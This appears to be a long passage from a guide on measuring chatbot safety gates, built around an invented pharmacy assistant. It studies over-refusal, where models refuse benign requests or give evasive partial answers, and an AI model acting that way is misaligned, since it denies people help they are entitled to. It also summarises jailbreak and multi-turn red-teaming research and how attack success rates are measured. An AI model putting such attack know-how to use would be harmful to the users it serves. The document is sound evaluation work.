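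Another study compared 17 attack methods across eight models, giving each attack about 50 tries but the plain request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times on Llama 2 7B, which that study had ranked among the safest models, with a setting that made its replies very random. The success rate was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best of the 17 methods on this model and below 0.6 for most of them. The judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and some of the "harmful" prompts were ones a chatbot may properly answer. Even so, much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness could have come from asking 50 times.

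Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 32% for an attack with one reply per goal and 64% for another with up to 25. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also reduced the second attack's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

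Attackers can vary their method as well as repeat it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one published attack in nine configurations against 100 goals. On the model Mistral 7B, the average success rate was 39.7% and the best configuration reached 69%. Each of the attack's three templates worked on some goals that the others missed, so an attacker who tried all three at their longest setting would have succeeded on 88%. A second attack, tested on Llama 3.1 8B in 36 configurations, succeeded on 17% of goals in its best configuration, but 43% of goals were reached by at least one configuration. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend that researchers publish the average, the best result and the combined figure. The combined figure is usually the most relevant for a chatbot's defenders, because an attacker can try more than one configuration.

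### One message or a whole conversation

Measured success rates can be very different depending on whether a test gives the attacker one message or a whole conversation. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental-health counsellors. A language model played the client for up to ten turns and tried to draw the counsellor into harmful behaviour, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. If the conversation did not do enough harm, the test revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. Between 91.4% and 99.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

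The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Limiting the client to one message had the largest effect. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of how many ten-reply conversations would contain at least one failure if each reply failed independently at the single-message rate.

| Model | Whole conversation | Single message | Ten independent replies at the single-message rate |
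|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.8% | 50.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 14.5% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.0% | 16.0% | 83% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that many serious failures emerge only over a sustained conversation. The calculation suggests that part of the explanation is simpler, because a model that replies ten times has ten chances to fail. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the judge rated whole conversations and the replies within a conversation are not independent. Comparing one ten-turn conversation with ten unrelated single messages would separate the two effects. Under either explanation, a single-message test would have made Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look far safer as counsellors than they were.

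Refusal rates did not predict which models would resist attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 85.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash one of 3.8%, but attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against both. A model can refuse at one turn and give a harmful reply at another, and in counselling a curt refusal may itself be harmful. The pharmacy therefore cannot calculate its attack success rate by subtracting its refusal rate from 100%. It also cannot treat a low attack success rate as proof of good judgement if the assistant refuses nearly everything.

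These rates apply to simulated clients. The same model, GPT-4o mini, played the client, revised the attacks and judged the results. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models because of the cost. The gap in success rates between single-message attacks and conversations is more likely to carry over to the pharmacy than the exact percentages.

### What counts as a success

Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the judge rated the conversation's harm at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one of their examples of a 2, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous. The counsellor remarks that the client doesn't seem too concerned about the risks and asks why they feel that way. Leaving that belief uncorrected is a fault in a counsellor and would be one in a pharmacy's assistant. But a reader who learns only that 97% of attacks succeeded may imagine something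 much worse.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues report that there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require an answer that serves the harmful purpose. This is one reason they could not reproduce some published success rates. Their own rules give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation, so a reply that condemns poisoning and then explains how to do it counts.

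An attack can rank first by one measure of success and last by another. Nguyen and colleagues used three procedures to judge eight attacks on three small models. An attack that relied on translation succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, and 62.7% of the time according to a trained classifier. It ranked first by both measures. When a model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the attack got 2.7%, the lowest score of the eight. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

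A strict definition can also count replies that some people would consider responsible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a reply that declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but gave specific advice on injecting it more safely. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flags replies like this for their procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. A pharmacist who works with drug users might prefer such a reply to a bare refusal. The pharmacy has to decide in its written policy whether such replies are acceptable before it can judge whether a 5% attack success rate is bad.

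It is harder to say whether an attack succeeded when the chatbot supplies only part of what the attacker wants. One outside firm spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on software. It never obtained a complete one from that model alone, but in four sessions it reached a working attack by combining the model's answers with a weaker model's output. Anthropic argues that its policy allowed the individual requests and that the weaker model supplied the critical steps. Those sessions count as four successes if the threat model includes attackers who use a second system, and as none if it doesn't.

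### Why the rate does not describe ordinary use

An attack success rate measures how often people who pursue a particular goal in a particular way get what they want, not how many people try.

The invented pharmacy has 800 harmful conversations in the month. Suppose that 780 of those customers ask once, in plain words, and get a harmful answer 1% of the time. The other 20 try ten different wordings in the same conversation, and 40% of them succeed. Each group then gets about 8 harmful answers, for a total of 16, or 2% of the harmful conversations. Applying the 40% rate to all 800 would wrongly predict 320. The 40% rate still matters because those 20 customers are the most determined, and their number could grow quickly if one of them posts a working method online.

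Developers also choose difficult test prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve systems, and then preferred those that most of the other systems had handled safely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a benchmark of real conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

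Such selection also affects comparisons between models. The card reports results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expected the earlier models to do worse on them, so part of Astra's lead may be due to the prompts having targeted those models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. This guards against memorised defences but does not remove the earlier models' disadvantage.

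### What system cards count

Developers publish most of their safety figures in system cards, the documents they release with a new model. The figures below, all from autumn 2026 launches, look similar but measure different things.

| Published figure | What it counts | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% (OpenAI) | Requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking | Jailbreak prompts |
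| GPT-6 Astra withstands 99.79% (OpenAI) | Single queries in which outside content contains malicious instructions | Automated attacks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless reply to 94.67% (Anthropic) | Single harmful requests, with no operator's instructions | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless reply to 99.53% (Anthropic) | The same kind of requests, with the instructions used on the claude.ai website | None |
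| Claude Fable 5.1 gives useful information for 2 of 200 queries (Anthropic) | Queries, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses | An outside firm's automated attacker, in conversation |

OpenAI's 91.5% and Anthropic's 94.67% are only about three points apart, but they aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's is a result under attack and Anthropic's is for plain requests. Neither includes every layer that protects customers. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card without the filters it uses in its products, and Anthropic left out live monitoring. In Anthropic's tests, adding one layer, the website's instructions, cut the share of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%. An operator that builds on the bare model, as the pharmacy would, starts from 5.33% and gets whatever protection its own instructions and filters add.

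OpenAI's 91.5% also doesn't show how much repeated tries would help an attacker. If every request had the same independent 8.5% chance of failure on each try, ten tries would break through 59% of the time, but if the same requests failed every time, extra tries would not help. In another test in the GPT-6 Astra card, automated attackers hold a conversation and change their strategy in response to the model's answers. OpenAI reports how the result changes with the number of attempts, n, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Results across different values of n are more informative than any single percentage for a gate that faces persistent people.

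Anthropic also sets a limit in one of its tests, where an attacking model can make up to 400 calls to a protected Claude model. The attacking model is told when a filter has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A real attacker may not get such clear feedback, but may also be able to make more than 400 calls. The pharmacy could base its own limit on how many tries the website allows before blocking an account.

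### What a reported rate must state

Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal all make recommendations for reporting. Together they imply that two attack success rates are comparable only if their reports give matching answers on these points:

- **Goals:** how many there were, who chose them and how, and the rate for each kind of harm
- **Attacker:** the methods and configurations, any other models or tools, and whether the attacker could adapt to replies
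- **Tries:** the largest number per goal, when testing stopped, and whether the rate is a share of goals or of replies
- **Length:** one message or a conversation, and the largest number of turns
- **Success:** the written definition, the judge, and the judge's error rates on this system and this kind of attack
- **System:** the model version and settings, and which layers of the gate were switched on
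- **Baseline:** the result for the same goals asked plainly, with the same number of tries
- **Uncertainty:** an interval that allows for the number of goals, and the variation between complete repeats of the test

The pharmacy can report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Two pharmacists chose 100 harmful goals before testing began. We tested the full website, with all filters on, in conversations of up to eight turns. A pharmacist confirmed every success against our written policy. Attackers reached 3 goals on the first try and 12 within ten tries (95% interval 7% to 20%). Plain requests, also repeated ten times, reached 4 goals."

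## Measuring false refusals

An assistant that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless to its customers. The false refusal rate, which many researchers call the over-refusal rate, is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. At a rate of 2% on ordinary requests, the fictional pharmacy's assistant would turn away 1,900 customers a month.

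### Which requests count as legitimate

The definition is a simple fraction:

false refusal rate = (legitimate requests refused) / (legitimate requests).

Measuring false refusals depends on which requests count as legitimate, and a legitimate request can contain harmful material. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the abuse. They classified the text and the task separately, and counted a refusal as false whenever the task was acceptable, however toxic the text. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies the same rule to tasks such as translation. By this rule, a pharmacy customer makes a legitimate request by pasting in a forum post that recommends a dangerous dose and asking whether it is true.

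A false refusal rate is the share of safe prompts a chatbot refuses, so harmful requests do not belong in the denominator. XSTest, the oldest benchmark for false refusals, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) specifies that only the 250 count. Ten refused safe prompts are 4% of 250 but 2.2% of all 450. Researchers also remove some of the safe prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 from XSTest and a hand-filtered 962 from a larger benchmark, then averaged the two rates. Two papers can therefore both report XSTest results based on different sets of prompts.

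The pharmacy's denominator should include its ambiguous conversations, because refusing those is also an error. The two rates should be reported separately, though. If the assistant refused 2% of the 95,000 ordinary conversations and 10% of the 4,000 ambiguous ones, the combined rate would be 2.3%, which obscures the much higher rate in the second group. Refusals of the 200 customers at serious risk should also be counted separately, since those customers needed a pharmacist rather than an answer.

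Some managers will ask instead what share of refusals are mistakes. Even if the gate refused all 800 harmful conversations, 1,900 of its 2,700 refusals, or 70%, would go to ordinary customers.

Measuring false refusals also requires someone to label which requests are legitimate. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take sound as input, using speech that sounds harmful paired with background noise that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of an emergency response. Four language models voted on whether each pair was benign. Three people then checked a tenth of the samples and, by majority vote, judged 95.3% of them benign in context, so about one sample in twenty may not belong in the denominator of the false refusal rate. That hardly matters in this study, where average refusal rates ran from 17.8% to 66.2%, but in a test of a gate that refuses 2% of legitimate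 requests, mislabelled cases could account for every refusal. Letting models vote may also exclude legitimate requests that most models misread, which are the ones a gate is most likely to refuse.

### From 250 prompts to 80,000

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gives a short history of these benchmarks. The first, XSTest (2023), used handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Such prompts typically contain an alarming word with an innocent meaning, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Later researchers used language models to write much larger sets. PHTest has 3,260 prompts, and *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000, including a hard subset of about 1,000. *OR-Bench* also has 600 toxic prompts to check that a model still refuses what it should.

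Medical versions exist too, such as CARES, which *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites as showing that models may answer harmful medical prompts and refuse safe ones. *OpenMTB-Audit* has its own measure, "clinical over-refusal", for models that check cancer-treatment recommendations. It includes cases in which the model approves a recommendation without the caveats it needs, which most people would call the opposite of a refusal.

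Current models hardly ever fail the oldest tests for false refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studies whether a model is more likely to grant a small request after refusing a larger one. To find refusals, Jordan first sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models in August 2026. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which the models themselves refused prompts that the collections label benign.

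| Collection | Prompts | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| PHTest, benign part | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

These models refuse between one and seven prompts on XSTest, so the test no longer separates them well. The low rates may reflect better judgement, but the prompts have been public since 2023 and could have influenced training. The same models still refuse many prompts in newer collections.

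Refusal rates depend on how the prompts were chosen, so high rates on those collections do not mean that models refuse a third of everyday requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected prompts close to the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, and found much higher refusal rates than on the general OR-Bench pool. The pharmacy has to measure its 2% on its own traffic. XSTest is still worth running as a quick check after each change to the gate, since a jump from one refusal to twenty would mean something had broken.

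### How the detector changes the number

Jordan counted refusals in the same 7,664 conversations in two ways. The first method looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply. In the second, two models from other companies judged each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both agreed. The provider's own filter also stopped some prompts before the model could finish a reply, and the last row of the table includes those prompts.

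| Method | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Two judges | 20.9% | 11.5% |
| Two judges, plus prompts the filter blocked | 20.9% | 20.7% |

Judging by stock refusal phrases, GPT-5 mini appears to refuse nearly five times as often as Opus 5. Much of that gap comes from style, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to refuse conversationally. The judges found that Opus 5 wrote refusals to 790 (11.5%) of the 6,870 prompts that the filter let through. Adding the 794 blocked prompts brings its refusal rate to 20.7% of the full set, almost the same as that of GPT-5 mini, which had no such blocks. These are overall refusal rates, not false refusal rates, because the 7,664 prompts include 601 harmful and 1,149 controversial ones. However, a phrase detector would make the same mistakes on legitimate requests.

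Phrase matching works better when it counts only phrases at the start of a reply. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 matches by hand and found that four were false, all with the phrase in the middle of a real answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared detectors with three people who labelled replies to all 450 XSTest prompts. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, agreed with each person 88% to 95% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. Phrase matching agreed with them 84% to 88% of the time.

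A general safety classifier is a poor tool for measuring false refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a needless refusal is harmless text, so a classifier that looks for harmful text will correctly label it "safe" and fail to count it as a false refusal.

Good detectors can also mistake a question for a refusal. One XSTest prompt asks where to take a friend out for dinner, and one model replied by asking for more information about the friend. The three people disagreed about that reply, and WildGuard labeled it a refusal. In the pharmacy's child version, such a detector might count the question about the child's weight as a false refusal, even though asking is the correct action. Jordan's judges had a separate label for replies that only ask for a missing fact. Under their instructions, a correction of a false premise counts as an answer if the user wanted information,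 and an offer to do a different task counts as a refusal.

Judges tend to find too many refusals. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan disagreed with them on 8 of the 89. In seven of the eight, the judges had found a refusal or a partial answer where Jordan saw an answer. Technical failures can make the measured refusal rate too low. *Safety for Whom?* counted any WildGuard output its software could not read as "not a refusal" and did not record how often this happened. The pharmacy should count unreadable verdicts separately.

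### Which layer refused

On OR-Bench-Hard, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter caused nearly three quarters of these refusals, but someone who knew only the 23.6% total might blame the model.

The fictional pharmacy's website may show customers the same apology whichever layer refused, but the staff need to know which layer it was because that determines who can repair the fault.

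| Layer that refused | Who can change it | What they could try |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's input filter | The pharmacy | Loosen a rule or raise the threshold |
| The model supplier's filter | The supplier | Correct the filter; meanwhile, the pharmacy can send examples or consider another model |
| The language model | The pharmacy in part, the supplier in full | Reword the assistant's instructions; retrain the model |
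| The pharmacy's output filter | The pharmacy | Correct the rule that rejected the draft |

Jordan identified the layers from the stop reasons and error codes that suppliers return with each reply, and the pharmacy's log should keep those codes. Without them, the staff could spend weeks rewording instructions for a model that never received the blocked messages. Removing a filter may also reduce refusals by less than the filter's share of the total, because the model may refuse some of the messages the filter used to block.

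### Why the refusal rate misranks models

A gate that rarely refuses legitimate requests may also rarely refuse harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of refusal in biology, using 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple set the same protein-design task and differ only in the target. The benign target is a human protein with no security concerns. The borderline target comes from a dangerous or high-priority disease organism. The dual-use target, where the work could serve good or harmful ends, is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

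Each of 19 models received every prompt five times in May 2026, and outside models judged the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. To find out whether the models refused the right prompts, the researchers calculated Youden's J, the same difference that measures how well a judge tells failures from acceptable replies:

J = sensitivity − false alarm rate.

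Sensitivity here is the share of dual-use prompts that a model refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign prompts it refuses. J is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. It is 1 if the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and negative if it refuses benign prompts more often than dual-use ones. It is 0 if the model refuses both equally often, whether always, never or at random.

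| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

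Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. The rankings differ because the refusal rate combines refusals of dual-use and benign prompts, while J subtracts the false alarm rate from sensitivity. With equal numbers of benign and dual-use prompts, the refusal rate would be (sensitivity + false alarm rate) / 2, which a model can raise by refusing more prompts of either kind. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so a stricter successor could not improve its sensitivity. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign, and J fell by about two thirds.

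Whether J measures good judgement depends on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. These prompts state an ordinary research purpose, and Weidener and colleagues told each model that it was a computational biology research assistant. A scientist trying to block a toxin would call a refusal false. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for harm, with no defensive or medical purpose. Calculating sensitivity from those prompts instead raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.132 to 0.922 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.379 to 0.064. The researchers prefer to use the dual-use prompts because they are a harder and more relevant test. But they acknowledge that no experts have checked whether refusals of the dual-use prompts were warranted, and the alternative rests on only 15 prompts. Anyone who publishes a J should say which requests they counted as needing a refusal.

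Weidener and colleagues also tried four alternative sets of instructions on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because one set included an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The researchers suspect that a filter or fixed policy in Anthropic's service produces most of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals, since 2,218 cited safety policy. If so, an operator's instructions could do little to change them.

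J is also limited for an operator because it gives both kinds of error equal weight, however common they are. Suppose one version of the invented pharmacy's gate refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of ordinary ones, for a J of 0.96. A second version refuses 99.5% and 3%, for a slightly better J of 0.965. In a month, the second version would refuse 12 more harmful conversations and 950 more ordinary ones. Whether that is better for the operator depends on the harm that answering those 12 harmful conversations could do, which J leaves out.

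### Partial answers

A chatbot can withhold most of an answer without refusing. In RefusalBench, judges labelled 20.0% of replies to benign prompts as refusals, and the figure rises to about 38% if partial answers are included. Nine of the 18 most advanced models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly answered 64.3% of the dual-use prompts and directly refused 6.4%, so a yes-or-no refusal label would not record its most common behaviour.

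The safety gate does not cause every partial answer. Weidener and colleagues examined the reasons in nine models' partial answers to dual-use prompts and found that only 32.4% involved safety. A model may also leave something out because it lacks information.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to different kinds of refusal, describes partial compliance as giving general information that the user cannot act on, without any sign of refusal. For example, a pharmacy customer might ask whether they can take a particular antihistamine with a particular antidepressant, and the chatbot might reply that some medicines interact and that the customer should read the leaflet. No phrase matcher would flag that reply, even though the reply tells the customer nothing useful.

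Partial refusals are hard to label consistently. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97.2% of refusals but only 48.6% of partial refusals. Studies also define refusal differently. Im and colleagues count a correctly rewritten text with added moral advice as a partial refusal and include it in their rates, which range from about 3% to 32% depending on the model and the collection. *HealMed* (2026), which tested four models on medical questions in nine languages, counted only explicit refusals with no useful information and found at most 0.44% overall. Because of these differences, comparing the rates would mean little even if the models and tasks were the same.

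The pharmacy's four-action scheme counts a limited answer as an answer, so the staff should check completeness separately. They could ask the judge whether the reply contains the fact the customer requested, such as whether the two named medicines interact. They could then publish the refusal rate alongside the share of legitimate requests that got neither the fact nor a justified question or handover. The second rate would always be at least as high, and the gap would show how much of the problem the refusal rate misses.

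### Uneven refusals

An overall rate of 2% can hide a much higher rate for some customers. Im and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

bias ratio = (a group's share of false refusals) / (the group's share of all requests).

The study grouped texts by the target of the hate speech that the model was supposed to rewrite. Across nine models and three English collections, the bias ratio averaged 1.63 for texts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. If customers writing in a second language account for 10% of the pharmacy's ordinary conversations and 25% of its false refusals, their bias ratio is 2.5. With an overall false refusal rate of 2%, the assistant refuses 5% of their requests and about 1.7% of everyone else's.

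HealMed found a small difference in refusal rates between languages that an English-only test set would have missed. GPT-4o refused none of the English medical questions, 1.5% of those in Swahili and 2.0% of those in Zulu. Three newer models refused almost none overall.

The details users give about themselves can affect a chatbot's replies more than their writing style does. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested the model Gemma 3 with users who either stated their race or wrote in a dialect associated with it. Explicit refusals were rare, with 38 in the whole dataset, but evasive replies were common. The model evaded 28.6% of requests from users who said they were Black, 20.0% from users who said they were White, and 5.3% when African American Vernacular English was the only sign of the user's race. Few pharmacy customers mention their race, but many mention pregnancy, age or a diagnosis.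 The staff can test the effect of each detail by adding a sentence that mentions it to the same request.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues warn against attributing too much to identity. They asked 16 open models to label texts as a particular kind of person, out of 15, would label them, and identified refusals by their opening phrases. The choice of model affected the refusal rate most, followed by the task, the kind of person and the wording. When judging offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.10%, although Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. Some of these refusals may be defensible, such as declining to guess what a Black person would find offensive.

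A comparison between groups also has to account for what each group asks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that raw gaps in refusal rates can mislead because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark. At the pharmacy, older customers might be refused more often because they ask more about strong painkillers. Comparing refusals of the same question from customers of different ages would show whether age itself matters. The staff also need to measure refusals directly because, as *Refusal Is Not Scored* argues, a bias test that scores only the content of replies will miss uneven refusals.

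### Weighing 1,900 refusals

The false refusal rate gives every refusal the same weight. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harm caused by omissions in clinical advice, objects that the usual scores treat refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to triage a patient. It suggests that training may encourage false refusals, because refusing becomes the safer choice for the model if developers penalise dangerous replies heavily and omissions hardly at all.

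Pharmacists at the invented pharmacy could read a sample of the refused conversations and estimate what would probably happen to each customer. Their estimates, extrapolated to all 1,900 refusals, might look like this.

| Likely result of the refusal (invented) | Customers | Severity | Customers × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer in the leaflet or by phone | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Delays or skips a dose | 600 | 5 | 3,000 |
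| Stops a necessary medicine or combines two that interact badly | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |

The last group contains about 5% of the refused customers but accounts for 54% of the weighted total of 9,200. Preventing 400 of the mildest refusals would cut the false refusal rate by a fifth and the weighted total by 4%. Preventing the 100 worst would do far more good, but would only lower the rate from 2% to about 1.9%. The last group's share of the weighted total would drop to 19% if the pharmacists set the highest severity at 10 instead of 50, so the staff should publish the number of customers in each row along with any total.

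Asking again often does not help a customer who meets a refusal. Jordan sent each refused prompt from the benign and controversial collections four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts then got a mixture of refusals and answers, though looser rules for borderline replies raised the share as high as 34.5%. Changing what the request asks for worked much better. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them every time. But an explanation may not be what the customer needs. For example, an account of how a drug leaves the body is not much help to someone who wants to know when to take the next tablet.

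A refusal can also affect how a chatbot responds to the next request. In Jordan's main experiment, refusing an unrelated request first made five of nine models less likely to answer a later question, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, and made two Claude models more likely to answer it. The later questions were requests for critical opinions about institutions such as airlines, a very different subject from medicines. But refusing an unrelated request first also reduced answers to prompts from the public collections, wherever the sample was reasonably large. A pharmacy customer who has just received a false refusal may therefore be more likely to receive another.

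How a refusal ends also matters. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how users and mental-health professionals experience refusals, and recommends designs that neither add to a person's distress nor cut off their path to care. Scoring rules can be too generous to refusals that mention other help. IatroBench's rubric limits the omission score to 1 whenever a refusal refers the user to help they can act on, and the paper identifies this as a blind spot that remains even with human raters. If the pharmacy's assistant refuses a question at two in the morning and says "ask your pharmacist", staff should score the refusal by whether the customer could reach one.

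## Measuring the burden of clarifying questions

A gate can often avoid a false refusal by asking a question, but the customer then has to read it, find the answer and type it, and some customers leave instead. Clarification burden is the turns, time and effort that a system's questions require of its users, plus the conversations users abandon because of them.

The burden of clarifying questions has no standard definition, and researchers tend to measure whichever part their project needs. *CLAIM* (2026) scores whether a question was necessary and how closely it matches a reference question. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts repeated and irrelevant questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of software agents on long tasks, lists three drawbacks of asking (interruption, delay and loss of the user's trust) but leaves the pricing of users' time to future work. Anyone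 who evaluates a gate therefore has to combine several partial measures.

| Part of the burden | How to measure it | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with a question | Count conversations with at least one question, separately for each kind of request | Whether the question was necessary |
| Questions per conversation | Average the number of facts requested, and report the highest | Whether the questions were worth answering |
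| Unnecessary and repeated questions | Label whether any plausible answer would have changed the reply, and whether the customer had already given it | Questions the assistant should have asked but didn't |
| Unanswerable questions | Count replies such as "I don't know" | Customers who guess |
| Added time | Time the gap between the question and the customer's reply | Customers who never reply |
| Abandonment | Compare how many customers leave after a question with how many leave at that point without one | Why they left |

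Suppose the invented pharmacy's assistant asks one question in 75% of its 4,000 ambiguous conversations and in 6% of its 95,000 ordinary ones, and none in the rest. It then asks 3,000 useful questions and 5,700 unnecessary ones. The assistant is more than twelve times as likely to ask a question in an ambiguous conversation as in an ordinary one, but about two thirds of its questions are unnecessary because there are 24 times as many ordinary conversations. If each question takes 20 seconds, the unnecessary ones waste about 32 hours of customers' time a month.

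That total is useful for comparing versions of the gate. Halving the false alarm rate to 3% would save nearly 16 hours. But each customer loses only 20 seconds, and the total leaves out the 1,000 ambiguous conversations in which the assistant should have asked a question but didn't. A gate that never asked anything would have no clarification burden, so the pharmacy should always publish the 75% beside the 32 hours.

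Test messages can understate the burden of clarifying questions. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that turns health professionals' questions into database queries. The system asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that users wrote freely, but after fewer than 2% of those that the researchers had fixed or the system had suggested, because people leave things out when they write for themselves. The results for necessary questions give some reason for optimism, since 40 of the 42 clarification exchanges resolved the uncertainty, 36 of them in one round. However, the users were professionals taking part in a study, and a customer with a headache may have less patience.

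### Which questions are a burden

The number of questions in a conversation is a good measure of how burdensome the questions are, but not of how tiring the conversation is. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two professional annotators compared pairs of transcripts without knowing which system produced them. When one conversation had more questions, they judged its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of their answers, excluding ties, but judged the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%. Sixty other pairs had equal numbers of questions but differed on a score that combined how worthwhile each question was with how much effort it took to read. The annotators found the conversation that scored worse more tiring 75.0% of the time, and nearly all of that agreement came from how worthwhile the questions were. Because the annotators were reading other people's conversations, their answers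 may understate how irritating it is to be in one.

The count also depends on how a single question is defined. In Pu and colleagues' analysis, the most common fault was the compound question, which asks for several things at once. A pharmacy assistant that asks for a child's weight, age, last dose and other medicines in one message requests four facts in one turn, so counting turns would favor bundling them.

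Some questions ask for facts the user doesn't have. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with 500 software bug reports from which they had removed information. They called a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't, unanswerable if neither did, and redundant if the shortened report already gave it. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. As the number of questions rose, the answerable share fell and the rate of successful repairs levelled off.

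The researchers then trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The agent repaired 36.8% of the bugs when it received replies to the small model's questions, and 35.6% when it received replies to GPT-5's. It repaired 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full report. When the researchers dropped answerability from the training, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, which removed most of the benefit. A simulated user answered every question from the full report, which is only a rough substitute for what a real person knows.

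The pharmacy can apply the same idea when it words its questions. Most parents can read out the strength printed on a bottle, but few can say how many milligrams per kilogram their child has had today. The log will show which parents reply that they don't know, but not which ones guess. A guessed weight is worse than a missing one because the assistant will calculate a dose from it.

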